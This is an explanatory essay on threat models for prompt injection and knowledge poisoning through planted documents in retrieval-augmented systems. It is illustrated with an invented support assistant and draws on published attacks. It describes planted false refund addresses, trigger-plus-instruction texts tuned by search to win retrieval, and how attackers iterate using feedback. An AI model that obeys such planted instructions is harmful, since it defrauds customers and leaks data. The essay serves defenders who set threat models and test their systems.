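# Threat models for prompt injection by an attacker who plants retrieved documents and can keep trying

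## How a language model comes to read documents written by outsiders

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a query and gives them to a language model along with the query. A language model on its own can draw only on its training data, which stops at some date and leaves out a company's private files. Since about 2020, engineers have therefore connected models to a collection of documents, called the corpus, that they can update without retraining the model. New text takes effect as soon as the system has indexed it. This makes the design practical but also creates a security problem, because in many deployments people outside the organisation can write some of that text. A planted document is any document or edit that an attacker has written into the corpus.

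In an invented example, a company sells equipment from several manufacturers and runs a support assistant. The assistant reads partner manuals, public web pages, customer tickets and staff mail, and it can send replies. The company re-indexes all four sources every night.

### From the nightly index to the reply

A customer asks how to get a refund for a damaged pump. The answer depends largely on an indexing job that ran the night before. The job collected new and changed documents, extracted their text and split it into passages, which the system indexes and retrieves as units. Splitting a manual can separate the refund procedure from the title page that names the author. Unless the job labels every passage with its origin, nobody using the retrieved procedure can tell where it came from.

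For each passage the job then computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. When the question arrives, the retriever computes an embedding for it too and compares. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the comparison as

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where Q is the question, T a passage, f_Q and f_T the encoders that turn them into embeddings (one encoder may do both jobs), and Sim a measure of closeness, such as the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one draws them as arrows. Take embeddings of two numbers, far shorter than real ones. A question at (0.8, 0.6) then scores 0.96 against a passage at (0.6, 0.8), 0.8 against one at (1, 0) and 0.6 against one at (0, 1). The retriever passes on only the k passages with the highest scores, the top-k. If k is 2, the third passage never reaches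 the model.

The scoring formula doesn't account for who wrote a passage. The retriever returns only k passages, so a planted passage that ranks in the top k displaces a genuine one.

A short program now joins the company's standing instructions, the k passages and the customer's question, in that order, to form the prompt. The model continues this text with either an answer for the customer or a tool call. A tool call is a line in an agreed format that makes the surrounding software do something, in this case send an e-mail.

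Outsiders can write at the very beginning of this path, in all four sources.

| Source | Who outside the company can write there | How the text enters the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Partner manuals | A partner's staff, or anyone who has taken over a partner's account | The partner supplies a new revision |
| Public web pages | The owner of the page; on a wiki or forum, often any visitor | The indexing job fetches the page |
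| Customer tickets | Any customer | The ticket system stores the message |
| Staff mail | Anyone who knows a staff address | The message arrives in an indexed mailbox |

Attackers can get text into real corpora in similar ways. Zou and colleagues mention Wikipedia edits, fake news, malicious websites and, for a company's private database, an insider. They also cite a conservative estimate from earlier work that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

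Research on attacks has concentrated on the first part of this path, before retrieval. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path into six stages: external sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, context assembly, generation, and response and remediation. It sorts published work by the point at which an attack or defence first acts. Of the 64 papers mainly about an attack, 42 cover attacks that first act on the content of the corpus before retrieval, while only 4 of the 56 papers mainly about a defence cover defences that first act there. These counts depend on the survey's coding rules, and a language model did much of the screening, but reclassifying a few borderline papers would not close the gap.

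### One stream of text

A language model has no reliable way to treat retrieved passages strictly as material to consult, which makes planted passages a greater threat. The standing instructions, the passages and the question reach the model as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model's only operation on that sequence is to predict the next token. In a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. Whoever supplies the data can therefore try to supply instructions. NIST compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it.

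Prompt injection has a similar cause to SQL injection, but David C argues that the comparison is misleading about the cure in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database engine treats anything the user types as a value, even if it looks like a command. A language model has no equivalent separation between commands and data, because it only predicts the next token. David C therefore doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that a less privileged party can talk into using them on its behalf.

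Developers tag each stretch of text in a prompt to record whether it comes from the operator, the user or a tool. The intended rule is that text from a tool may inform the model but not command it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers to detect the effect of these tags on the model's internal states. They placed identical web text inside different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the tags' effect. When they then applied the classifiers to text whose style contradicted its tag, the results followed the style. For example, the classifiers mostly identified text as the user's when it was tagged as tool output but phrased like a user's request.

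Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that acts through tools) leak data, the success rate rose with the measured confusion, from 2% at the lowest level to 70% at the highest. This is only a correlation, but a further experiment with a different attack gives evidence of cause. Ye and colleagues had the injected text rephrased so that it kept its argument but no longer sounded like the role it imitated, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. For the support assistant, a "customer ticket" tag is therefore useful evidence, but an attacker who controls the ticket's wording can outweigh it.

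### The idea of an indirect attack

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and the first discussions assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) argued that an attacker with no access to a model could steer it by leaving instructions where an application would later fetch them. They named this indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's instructions are placed in content that the model reads while it works for someone else. The routes they described include web pages and social media posts that a search would bring up, e-mails that an assistant processes automatically, and text that users copy from an attacker's site and paste in themselves.

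"Not What You've Signed Up For" tested indirect prompt injection on three kinds of system: mock applications built on OpenAI's models, Microsoft's search chatbot Bing Chat, and the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. The mock applications had tools for search, e-mail, an address book and a memory, all of which returned prepared content. Bing Chat could read the page open in the browser, and instructions invisible to human visitors could steer it. Its filters let through requests in a page that they blocked when a user typed them, and in most cases the effect lasted for the rest of the conversation. Injections aimed at Copilot were much less effective when they sat inside a larger body of code.

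Greshake and colleagues demonstrated that the attack is possible but gave no success rates, because they left measuring a changing, interactive chat to later work. They did report that the first version of a prompt often worked, even with spelling mistakes. To avoid harming anyone, they planted nothing in public, so their texts never had to compete with genuine pages in live search results. Their work therefore shows that a model may obey a document, but not how often it will or how hard it is to get the document retrieved.

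### Direct injection, indirect injection and knowledge poisoning

NIST distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by the attacker's role in the interaction. In direct injection, the attacker is the system's primary user and needs only the ability to send it queries. In indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who can modify a resource that the system will read, and the primary user is often the victim. For example, if a customer types an instruction into the chat window telling the assistant to disclose someone else's ticket, the injection is direct. If the same customer files a ticket containing that instruction, and the assistant later retrieves the ticket while serving someone else, the injection is indirect, even though the attacker has an ordinary customer account.

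Knowledge poisoning means planting false statements, rather than instructions, so that the system gives a wrong answer. In the version that Zou and colleagues study, the attacker picks a question and the answer the system should give. In their example, a user asks who runs OpenAI and the system names Tim Cook. This attack differs from the older practice of poisoning a training set because it leaves the model's weights and training data unchanged. The model can give the wrong answer while still following the operator's instruction to answer from the documents.

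Zou and colleagues argue that poisoning is a separate attack from prompt injection for two reasons. Prompt injection takes no account of the retriever, and planted instructions are easier to detect than planted falsehoods. The first reason describes how people had built injections up to then, but a planted instruction also has to rank in the top-k to be retrieved. The second reason has more weight because it suggests that a filter that recognises commands could stop prompt injection but miss poisoning.

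Suppose an attacker slips a page into a partner manual that falsely states that refunds must be confirmed at a certain e-mail address, which belongs to the attacker. Grammatically, this is a statement about company procedure, but it also serves as an instruction to whoever handles refunds. If the assistant repeats it to the customer with the damaged pump, the customer writes to the attacker with an order number and perhaps bank details. That looks like knowledge poisoning, in which a false document leads to a wrong answer. If the assistant instead e-mails the address itself to "confirm" the refund, the same sentence has worked as an indirect injection. The page is identical in both cases, and the difference lies in what the company has allowed the assistant to do.

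Looking for the imperative mood would not settle whether the planted page is prompt injection or corpus poisoning, since its "must" sits in a declarative sentence. Nor would asking whom the page addresses, because a manual addresses anyone who carries out the procedure, which now includes the assistant. A filter that removed every instruction from retrieved text would also remove the genuine refund procedure, which is what the company connected the manuals for. The problem with the planted page is that it is false and its author had no authority to set refund policy, and neither fact shows in the wording. In their taxonomy, Xu and colleagues classify an attack by the point where it first acts, so several attacks that carry commands in planted documents count as corpus poisoning. It is more practical for a defender to ask what a planted document could bring about, in answers and in actions,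 than to decide which term applies.

### What a threat model is for

A threat model describes the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker a system is supposed to withstand. NIST sorts goals into disrupting a service, making it produce what the attacker wants, extracting private information and getting around restrictions on use. The capabilities it lists include sending queries, controlling resources that the model will read, controlling training data and altering the model itself. The attacker's knowledge can range from full access to the model's weights to almost nothing.

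Zou and colleagues study an attacker who wants the language model to give chosen answers to chosen questions. The attacker can insert a fixed number of texts for each question, but cannot read the rest of the corpus or query the language model. In one setting the attacker has the retriever's parameters, and in the other the attacker can neither see nor query the retriever. They justify the first setting partly by Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret, and partly because some real products use publicly available retrievers.

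Without such a statement, a security claim has no definite meaning. An assistant may resist documents planted by a stranger who can edit one web page and never sees a reply, yet fail against a partner who supplies forty manuals and has an account on the support site. Both are outsiders, but testing the assistant against the first provides almost no evidence about the second. The attacker in *PoisonedRAG* knows the retriever in one setting and not in the other, but in neither setting can the attacker question the system to see whether the planted text worked, as any customer of the invented company can.

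Tests of fixed attacks don't account for an attacker's ability to keep trying. When Ye and colleagues ran a standard injection against several models, it succeeded in 26% of attempts on one model and 0–2% on the others. A differently constructed text succeeded in 56–70% of attempts on the same task. In its discussion of direct attacks, NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what "actors with more time, resourcing, or luck" can do. David C expects that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, and adds that failures along the way, such as tool calls that go wrong, could warn the defender early.

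A customer can plant text in a ticket this afternoon, let the nightly job index it, then ask the assistant a question tomorrow morning and read the reply. If the planted text fails, the reply may contain clues about why, and the customer can try again in tomorrow night's indexing run. How do repeated attempts change the attacker's odds of success and the guarantees a defender can honestly give?

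## What a threat model for planted documents must state

Trying again the next night helps the customer only if the last reply revealed something and nobody has removed the ticket. A company can check both conditions in advance, but published threat models often omit one or both. A full description of an attacker who plants documents must state the attacker's goal, write access, knowledge, feedback, budget and time.

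| Item | What to state | Weak setting | Strong setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The outcome that counts as success | One chosen wrong answer to one chosen question | Any instruction the attacker likes, carried out whoever asks |
| Write access | Whether the attacker can add, edit or delete; how many documents; in which sources | Add one document to one source | Rewrite or delete genuine documents in several sources |
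| Knowledge | What the attacker knows beforehand about users' questions, the retriever, the model and the defence | Only that the assistant exists | All four in full, including parameters |
| Feedback | What the attacker observes after planting | Nothing | The retrieved passages, the reply and any scores, for every attempt |
| Budget | Money, computing power and number of questions | A few attempts by hand | Automated search on a large scale |
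| Time | How long the attacker can continue, and how often the corpus changes | A single planting | Longer than the defender's cycle of testing and review |

A threat model should state the attacker's goal specifically enough that two people reading the same log would agree on whether the attacker reached it. The goal also determines what the defender has to measure. *CODE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who wants a model to spend more reasoning tokens (the text it generates while working towards an answer) and still answer correctly. The planted passages increased token use more than fivefold on all five commercial models tested. A company that checked only whether its assistant's answers were right would not have noticed the attack until it was billed for the extra tokens.

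The number of documents an attacker can plant means little without the size of the corpus. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) allow the attacker one planted document per target question. But their 100 target questions share a corpus, so in their main test on the Natural Questions dataset, 100 planted documents sat beside only 115 to 127 genuine passages. Lu and colleagues warn against treating the results as if they came from retrieval over the full collection of 2.7 million documents.

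A threat model must also count documents and passages separately. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) limits the number of hostile passages among the top-k to k'. In its injection setting, the attacker adds up to k' passages and pushes out as many genuine ones. In its modification setting, the attacker rewrites and re-ranks up to k' existing passages. In both settings, k' does not measure how many documents the attacker had to plant or edit. If the nightly job splits a manual into sixty passages and five of them concern refunds, one edited manual could fill a top-5 by itself.

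A threat model should state separately whether the attacker can delete content. Lu and colleagues assume the attacker cannot, but a partner who uploads a new revision of a manual can do so in practice. If the revision removes the genuine refund procedure, the planted one no longer competes with it, and a defence that compares passages with each other has no genuine procedure to compare with the planted one.

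Threat models often summarise what the attacker knows with the label "black-box", but the label covers very different attackers, so it is safer to state what the attacker knows about each component. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues) uses it for an attacker who cannot see the corpus or any model's parameters, but who knows the user's question and can send any text to the embedding model and receive the resulting numbers. In *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a black-box attacker has no access to the retriever and doesn't even know what topics users ask about. Of the twelve earlier attack methods that *MIRAGE* compares, eleven require the attacker to know the exact question or at least its topic, and seven require gradients, which the attacker can compute only with a model's parameters. The attacker in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues,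 2026) also doesn't know where the indexing job will cut a document into passages, a detail that most descriptions omit.

Budget and time are easy to confuse because both limit the number of attempts. How many attempts fit into a month depends on where the feedback comes from. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) mentions an automated search method, GCG, that tunes 20 tokens of attack text in 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. An attacker who had to wait for the nightly index update before every query would need about 700 years, while one who could run the queries on their own hardware would be limited only by computing power.

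### Where the attacker's feedback comes from

An account on the product is the most direct source of feedback, because the customer can ask about the subject of a planted ticket and read the reply. If the assistant cites its sources, the customer learns whether the ticket ranked in the top-k. Without citations, the customer cannot tell whether the retriever passed over the ticket or the model ignored it. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, describes this kind of probing, in which attackers may identify the sources behind a RAG system from its documentation or from references in its answers. Another entry covers model outputs that developers never meant users to see, such as scores in logs or API responses. However, the assistant may search different documents for different people, so a customer's account may not show what staff see.

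Attackers can also build a copy of the system to experiment on, though they can copy some parts more faithfully than others. If the company uses a commercial embedding model, as in the setting of Chang and colleagues, the attacker can call the same model. The corpus is harder to reproduce. Chang and colleagues point out that their attacker can calculate how close a planted text is to a question but not the score it has to beat, because that score depends on documents the attacker cannot read. Lu and colleagues use a rougher copy, a stand-in language model that reads only the candidate document and the question. This tests whether the document influences a model's output, but not whether a retriever would retrieve it.

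Experiments on a copy leave no trace in the company's logs. MITRE notes that techniques for preparing an attack are hard to mitigate when attackers can carry them out offline. The copy may not need to be exact, because according to NIST, attack text that researchers developed on openly available models has also worked on closed ones.

Some companies publish their assistants' answers, for instance in a public help forum. An attacker can then read the answers to other people's questions without an account and without sending any suspicious queries. An attacker who owns a public web page can also check the server's log, which records every visit by the company's crawler (the program that fetches pages for the index). A new version of the page fetched on Tuesday night can affect answers on Wednesday, but the log doesn't show whether any question brought the page up. None of the threat models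 compared below counts published answers or crawler logs as feedback, though neither takes any skill to obtain.

The last channel opens when the attack works. If the customer with the damaged pump writes to the planted refund address, the attacker learns that the page worked. NIST describes injections that make a model forward e-mails to an attacker's inbox or send private data to a web address that the attacker controls, and each message that arrives confirms the attack that produced it. Silence is harder to interpret, because the page may have ranked too low, the model may have ignored it, or nobody may have asked about refunds that week.

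### The interaction as a game in rounds

These items fit together in a simple game between attacker and system. The notation is a synthesis and comes from none of the cited papers, although it borrows numbered time steps from Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, who propose a defence for systems whose sources keep changing. For the support assistant, one round is a night's indexing and the day that follows. In round t:

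1. The corpus is C_t = B_t ∪ P_t, where B_t contains the benign documents and P_t the planted ones.
2. A user asks a question q_t, and the retriever passes on the top-k passages from C_t.
3. The system, running with defence D_t, produces an output a_t, which includes the text of the reply and any tool calls.
4. The attacker sees a signal s_t, which may be empty, and edits the planted documents.

If K stands for what the attacker knew at the start, the attacker's method is a rule π for choosing the next set of planted documents:

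P_{t+1} = π(K, s_1, ..., s_t)

Write access limits how far P_{t+1} can differ from P_t, and the budget limits how much attackers can plant, ask and compute in total. Attackers who can delete or overwrite genuine documents can also change B_t. Experiments that attackers run on their own copy of the assistant happen between rounds and do not advance t. A real assistant answers many questions a day, so q_t and a_t then stand for all of that day's questions and outputs.

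A *static attacker* chooses the planted text without regard to D_t and keeps P_t the same in every round, for example by pasting in a well-known attack string and leaving it there. An *adaptive attacker* designs the planted text with knowledge of the defence, so K includes the design of D_t, but might plant the text once and never return. An *iterating attacker* chooses P_{t+1} based on the signals s_1 to s_t. A *patient attacker* is an iterating attacker for whom T is greater than L, where T is the last round the attacker can reach and L is the length, in rounds, of the defender's cycle of testing and review.

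In the literature, "adaptive" often covers both knowing the defence and learning from attempts. Nasr and colleagues define adaptive attackers as those who change their strategy to counter a defence's design, and the attacks they run also repeatedly improve candidate texts. Separating the two properties is useful because a company can influence one without the other. Keeping a filter secret keeps K small but does not change s_t. After thirty nights of seeing which tickets the assistant ignores, a customer who at first knew nothing about the filter may know it about as well as someone who has read its documentation.

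The game also needs a rule for winning. Let X_t be 1 if the output in round t meets the attacker's goal and 0 if it doesn't. Depending on the harm in question, a defender may care about any of the following:

- whether there is at least one success by round T, that is, whether X_1 + ... + X_T ≥ 1. This suits a goal that the attacker has to reach only once, such as getting the assistant to forward an e-mail with a password in it.
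- the number of successes, N_T = X_1 + ... + X_T. This suits harm that adds up, such as customers who write to the false refund address.
- the time to the first success, which is the smallest t with X_t = 1. This matters when the defender is working against the clock, for example because staff usually find and remove planted documents within ten days.

Suppose two attackers each succeed in 3 of 30 daily rounds, an attack success rate (the share of attempts that meet the goal) of 10%. The first succeeds on days 1, 2 and 3, and then the company updates its filter and stops the attack. The second fails for nearly four weeks, keeps adjusting the text and succeeds on days 28, 29 and 30. Their success rates are the same, but only the second attack still works on day 30.

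### How published threat models compare

The table below compares eight published threat models on the six items. Nasr and colleagues test defences against text that reaches the model directly, so their work has no corpus, but their three levels of access are a useful scale for the feedback an attacker receives.

| Threat model | Goal | Write access | Knowledge | Feedback | Budget | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
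| Chang and colleagues | System carries out any chosen instruction | Add one item | The question; no corpus contents, no parameters | Output of the embedding model | Limited calls to the embedding model | Not stated |
| Xiang and colleagues | Inaccurate answer | Add or alter up to k' retrieved passages | Everything, including users' questions | Not stated | No limit except k' | Not stated |
| Lu and colleagues | Chosen wrong answer to a chosen question | Add one document per question | The question; nothing about the victim's retriever or model | A stand-in model only | One document per question; capped revisions | Not stated |
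| Chen and colleagues, MIRAGE | False version of facts in a chosen source document | Add one document | The source document; no questions, corpus, retriever or model | Stand-in models only | One document | Not stated |
| Zhang and colleagues | More reasoning tokens, answers still correct | A small number of documents | No parameters or standing instructions | System outputs; the search also uses token counts | Capped number of revisions | Not stated |
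| Nie and colleagues | Chosen output to a target question | Add or edit a limited number of documents | Stand-in models of the same family; not the exact splitting | Stand-in models, or scores from the reranker | Limited number of documents | Not stated |
| Chen and colleagues, RADAR, static | Wrong answer | Add documents once | Likely sources and common methods; no parameters | Can query the system | Not stated | One planting |
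| Chen and colleagues, RADAR, dynamic | Wrong answer | Keep adding documents; the number retrieved varies | As in the static setting | Can query the system; signal that guides changes not stated | Not stated | Numbered steps of unstated length |
| Nasr and colleagues | Harmful content or hijacked actions, depending on the defence | No corpus | The defence's design; also parameters at the highest level | Internal states and gradients; or output scores; or final text only | Large computing resources | Not stated |

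(A reranker is a second model that re-orders the retrieved passages before the system passes the best of them on.)

Of the eight works, only RADAR includes time in its threat model. Chen and colleagues distinguish an attacker who plants documents once in a fixed corpus from one who can keep planting them, so that the number of hostile passages retrieved varies from step to step. They do not specify how long a step lasts or what the attacker reacts to. A random planting schedule could produce the same variation, so their dynamic attacker may or may not be iterating.

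Xiang and colleagues do not specify what feedback the attacker receives, but this omission is harmless within a single round. Their guarantee covers every possible set of up to k' hostile passages, and the attacker is already assumed to know everything, so feedback could not help the attacker find a worse set. However, the guarantee applies to a given question and a given set of genuine passages, and both can change overnight.

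In most of the other rows, the feedback comes from something other than the victim's running system. Zhang and colleagues' work shows why the exact signal matters. In their threat model, the attacker can send queries and observe outputs, but their search for better planted text also uses the target model's count of reasoning tokens. A customer using a chat window would probably never see that count, but someone who pays for direct access to the same model could see it and optimise the text there.

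The differences between rows also limit how far a result carries over to another setting. An attack that works for a weak attacker also works for a stronger one, who can leave the extra powers unused. MIRAGE succeeds with one document and no knowledge of users' questions, so its result is a concern for any comparable system that accepts documents from customers. A defence that protects against a strong attacker also protects against weaker ones. Neither inference holds if each attacker is stronger on a different item. Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything but controls at most k' passages. A partner who knows little about the assistant but can replace forty manuals may well exceed k', in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

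The standard reference works cover the six items unevenly. Besides goals and knowledge, NIST covers control of resources and query access, which correspond roughly to write access and feedback. It grades query access by how much the attacker can influence the generation settings and how much detail the model returns, such as whether the output includes scores for each token. It doesn't grade control of resources by the number of documents or by permission to delete. NIST leaves budget and time out of its list of capabilities and addresses them only under mitigations, where it suggests limiting queries per user and recommends that developers continue to evaluate a system after release.

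MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attackers' techniques. Its entry on crafting prompts mentions that an attacker may iterate until the prompt works consistently, and its *RAG Poisoning* entry describes planted content that contaminates a future conversation, so there can be a delay between planting and effect. Neither entry gives a number of attempts, cost or duration. Those figures don't belong in a general catalogue, so a company has to supply them for its own system.

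### A threat model for the support assistant

The invented company's threat model might begin by naming two attackers, an ordinary customer and an intruder who has taken over a partner's account. The company reviews its corpus and repeats its security tests every 30 days. All figures are invented.

| Item | Customer | Intruder in a partner's account |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Another customer receives a false refund address, or the assistant e-mails that address itself | The same |
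| Write access | Adds 5 tickets a day and any number of e-mails to staff; edits one public page that the company indexes; cannot delete company documents | Adds, rewrites or deletes text in 40 manuals |
| Knowledge | Common refund questions; the design of the assistant and its defences, but no parameters | The same, and the genuine text of the manuals |
| Feedback | Replies to the customer's own questions; crawler visits to the page; mail to the planted address | Replies through an ordinary customer account; mail to the planted address |
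| Budget | 200 questions a day; $500 for experiments on a copy | 200 questions a day; $20,000 for experiments on a copy |
| Time | 90 rounds | 14 rounds, after which the partner notices |

The customer is patient because 90 rounds exceed the company's cycle of 30, so the customer can learn from one review how to prepare for the next. The intruder isn't patient but can do far more in a single night. Neither attacker is stronger on every item, so the company has to test against both.

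Some of these entries are more certain than others. The company can look up the limit of 200 questions a day in its own settings, but that limit applies to each account, so a customer who registers five accounts can ask 1,000 questions and file 25 tickets a day. The company should check how hard it is to open another account before it treats 200 as the attacker's limit. It also needs to measure how many of the top-k passages one ticket or one manual can supply, which it can do by running typical refund questions against a test copy of the index.

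Once the table is complete, the company can make a claim that others can check. It could say, for example, that over 90 rounds against this customer, the probability that the assistant e-mails an unapproved address at least once is below a stated figure. The claim that the assistant "blocks 98% of injections" leaves out the number of rounds, the attacker's write access and whether the attacker saw the results of earlier attempts.

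### Does a strong attacker make every system look insecure?

Engineers may object that this test is unfair. An attacker who knows the design, can search automatically and has three months might defeat any assistant that reads outside text, so the test would not distinguish a careful design from a careless one. Xiang and colleagues accept a version of this point, arguing that when hostile passages outnumber the useful genuine ones, even a human reader could not work out the right answer from the passages alone. If a threat model allows that many hostile passages, no system whose answers depend only on what it retrieves can be secure under it.

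The traditional reply is Kerckhoffs's principle, from Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers. It assumes the enemy knows everything about a cipher except the key, which its users can change. Many ciphers remain secure under this assumption, and the ones that fail are those that relied on the enemy not knowing the method.

The principle also distinguishes between the support assistant's defences. A filter that works only because attackers don't know which phrases it looks for will fail once they find out, and nightly feedback helps them do so. RADAR assumes that attackers can often infer a system's sources, too, through repeated interactions. By contrast, if the mail software lets the assistant write only to the address in a customer's account record, knowing this rule doesn't help an attacker who can't change the record or the software that enforces the rule. It is therefore realistic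 to assume that a patient attacker knows the design, because it becomes less secret over time.

But the principle concerns only knowledge of the design and gives no reason to assume that an attacker can write to every source. A typical assistant also has nothing like a cryptographic key, a short secret that the company could replace after a leak to restore its protection. Write permissions are the closest equivalent, and an attacker who plants documents already has some of them.

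Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources. They cite Kerckhoffs for this, but they also want to know whether a defence works rather than how hard it is to break. They accept that computational difficulty can protect a system if an attack would need more computing than current technology can deliver, but not if a cluster of graphics processors could break the defence in 24 hours. That is a sensible standard for anyone who publishes a general claim of robustness. A company deciding whether to pay for stricter query limits instead needs to know how much time or money the limits would add to an attack, and Nasr and colleagues leave the efficiency of attacks to future work.

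The objection is more convincing for research on attacks. In MIRAGE, Chen and colleagues argue that studies underestimate the difficulty of a real attack when they give the attacker full access to the retriever or advance knowledge of users' questions. An attack that needs such access or knowledge may never threaten the support assistant, though a defence that holds against an attacker who has it is impressive.

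A company can answer the objection in practice by strengthening the assumed attacker one item at a time and recording where protection ends. It can assume full knowledge of the design throughout, raise the number of hostile passages from one, and then increase the number of rounds. Xiang and colleagues vary the number of passages in a similar way, concentrating on one hostile passage among ten and then testing larger numbers. Two assistants that both fail against an unlimited attacker can still differ greatly. One might fail against a single planted ticket on the first night, while the other fails only when an attacker has four passages in the top-k and two months to refine them.

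## Getting a planted document retrieved

To mislead the support assistant, a planted ticket has to outrank most of what the company's staff have written on the subject. Many published tests of prompt injection skip this step and put the hostile text straight into the prompt. How far their results apply to a retrieval system depends on how hard it is to get a planted ticket retrieved and whether the company would notice an attacker's repeated attempts.

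### Two conditions and their product

A planted text has to meet two conditions, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. To meet the retrieval condition, the text must be among the k passages that the retriever returns for the target question. To meet the generation condition, it must lead the model to produce what the attacker wants. A text outside the top-k never reaches the model, so

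P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(influences the output | retrieved)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The condition after the bar matters because the two events are related. A planted text ranks more easily where the corpus has few good passages on a question, and there the model also reads less that contradicts it. A test that pastes the text into the prompt for every question therefore doesn't measure the right-hand factor.

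In *MIRAGE*, Chen and colleagues report the two factors separately. They planted one document at a time in a corpus of biomedical literature, ran 1,000 trials and varied k. The last column of this table shows the product of their figures.

| k | Planted document in the top-k | Success once retrieved | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| 10 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 58.5% |
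| 20 | 95.1% | 62.8% | 59.7% |

With a larger k, the planted document was retrieved more often but competed with more genuine passages in the prompt, and the overall rate barely changed. Read alone, the retrieval column would suggest that raising k had made the system much less safe, and the next column would suggest the opposite.

Changes that help a planted document get retrieved can make it less persuasive, and vice versa. In an extreme case described by Zou and colleagues, a planted text that only repeats the user's question ranks very well but gives no answer. The *MIRAGE* experiments found a milder trade-off. When Chen and colleagues tuned their documents for retrieval alone, 80.3% reached the top five and 61.4% of those succeeded, for an overall success rate of 49%. Tuning for persuasion as well lowered retrieval to 75.7% but raised the overall success rate to 59%.

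### From meaningless strings to PoisonedRAG

*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang, Wettig and Chen, 2023) showed that an attacker could get meaningless text retrieved. The method uses the retriever's parameters to choose token replacements that move a passage's embedding closer to those of users' questions. According to Zou and colleagues, the resulting strings ranked highly for many kinds of questions but could not make a model give a chosen answer. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) re-implemented the method and mixed its output with genuine passages, and human annotators flagged 83.3% of the strings as suspicious.

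*PoisonedRAG* divides each planted text into two parts. Zou and colleagues first write a part that makes a language model give the target answer when the model reads nothing else. They then put a second part in front of it to get the text retrieved. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can tune this front part token by token, and one who doesn't uses the target question itself, because it closely matches what the user will ask.

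Zou and colleagues planted five such texts for each target question. On the Natural Questions dataset, with its 2,681,468 genuine texts, the version that repeats the question succeeded for 97% of target questions. Five earlier methods each succeeded for less than 70%.

The five texts matter as much as the 97% because, as Chang and colleagues report, this line of work usually sets k to 5, so five successful texts can fill the whole top-k and leave the model nothing genuine to read. This is hard to achieve, since each of the five has to outscore the best genuine passage, whereas a single planted text only has to outscore the fifth-best. Once the attacker achieves it, the generation condition becomes easy to meet.

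The same method is much weaker with a single planted text. Qian measured a success rate of 48.2%, and Chang and colleagues measured 58% with a different set-up. Qian warns against treating the 48.2% as a correction of the 97%, because the re-run also used a smaller corpus, invented target answers and a stricter test of success. Qian's test used a language model to judge whether the reply endorsed the false answer, whereas Zou and colleagues counted any reply that contained it.

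### A search that the victim cannot see

*PoisonedRAG* plants false answers, which are at least about the subject of the question, but a planted instruction may be unrelated to it. Earlier tests of indirect injection often made sure that the model would read the instruction, for example by having the user ask about the latest e-mail and making that e-mail the hostile one. In a January 2026 preprint, later published at USENIX Security, Chang and colleagues asked whether ordinary questions would ever retrieve such an instruction.

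They used 11 public test corpora of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, covering finance, medicine, fact-checking and other fields. For each of 100 questions per corpus, they planted one text containing an instruction to answer "Yes" whatever the question, and checked whether it reached the top five results. Without further work on the text, it never reached the top five in any corpus.

This zero applies to off-topic instructions. A false page about refunds is close to questions about refunds because of its content. In the *MIRAGE* experiments, the most basic planted documents were false versions of genuine articles, with no techniques applied to improve retrieval. They reached the top five results for 47.2% of questions.

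To get an off-topic instruction retrieved, Chang and colleagues split the planted text much as Zou and colleagues had. A short trigger fragment, usually ten tokens, has the sole job of winning retrieval. The attack fragment behind it carries the instruction. For a single planted text the retrieval condition then becomes an inequality:

cos(E(q), E(x ∥ a)) > s_k(q)

Here E is the embedding model, q is the question, x is the trigger, a is the attack fragment, ∥ joins the trigger and the fragment, and s_k(q) is the score of the k-th best genuine passage. Suppose again that the question is at (0.8, 0.6) and the genuine passages score 0.96, 0.8 and 0.6. If k is 2, a planted text must score above 0.8 to be retrieved. An instruction at (0, 1) scores 0.6, so it is not retrieved. If adding a trigger moves the combined text to about (0.5, 0.87), the score rises to 0.92 and the text displaces the passage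 that scored 0.8.

As the attacker can't see s_k(q), the practical aim is to make the left side as large as possible and hope that it suffices.

For this, Chang and colleagues adapted the cross-entropy method, a general search technique. The program starts by treating every token as equally likely at every position in the trigger. It draws a batch of random triggers, gets an embedding of each one combined with the attack fragment, and scores the embeddings against the question. Then it makes the tokens in the best-scoring triggers more likely and draws again. Access to a commercial embedding service is enough, because the program needs the scores but no knowledge of the model's internals.

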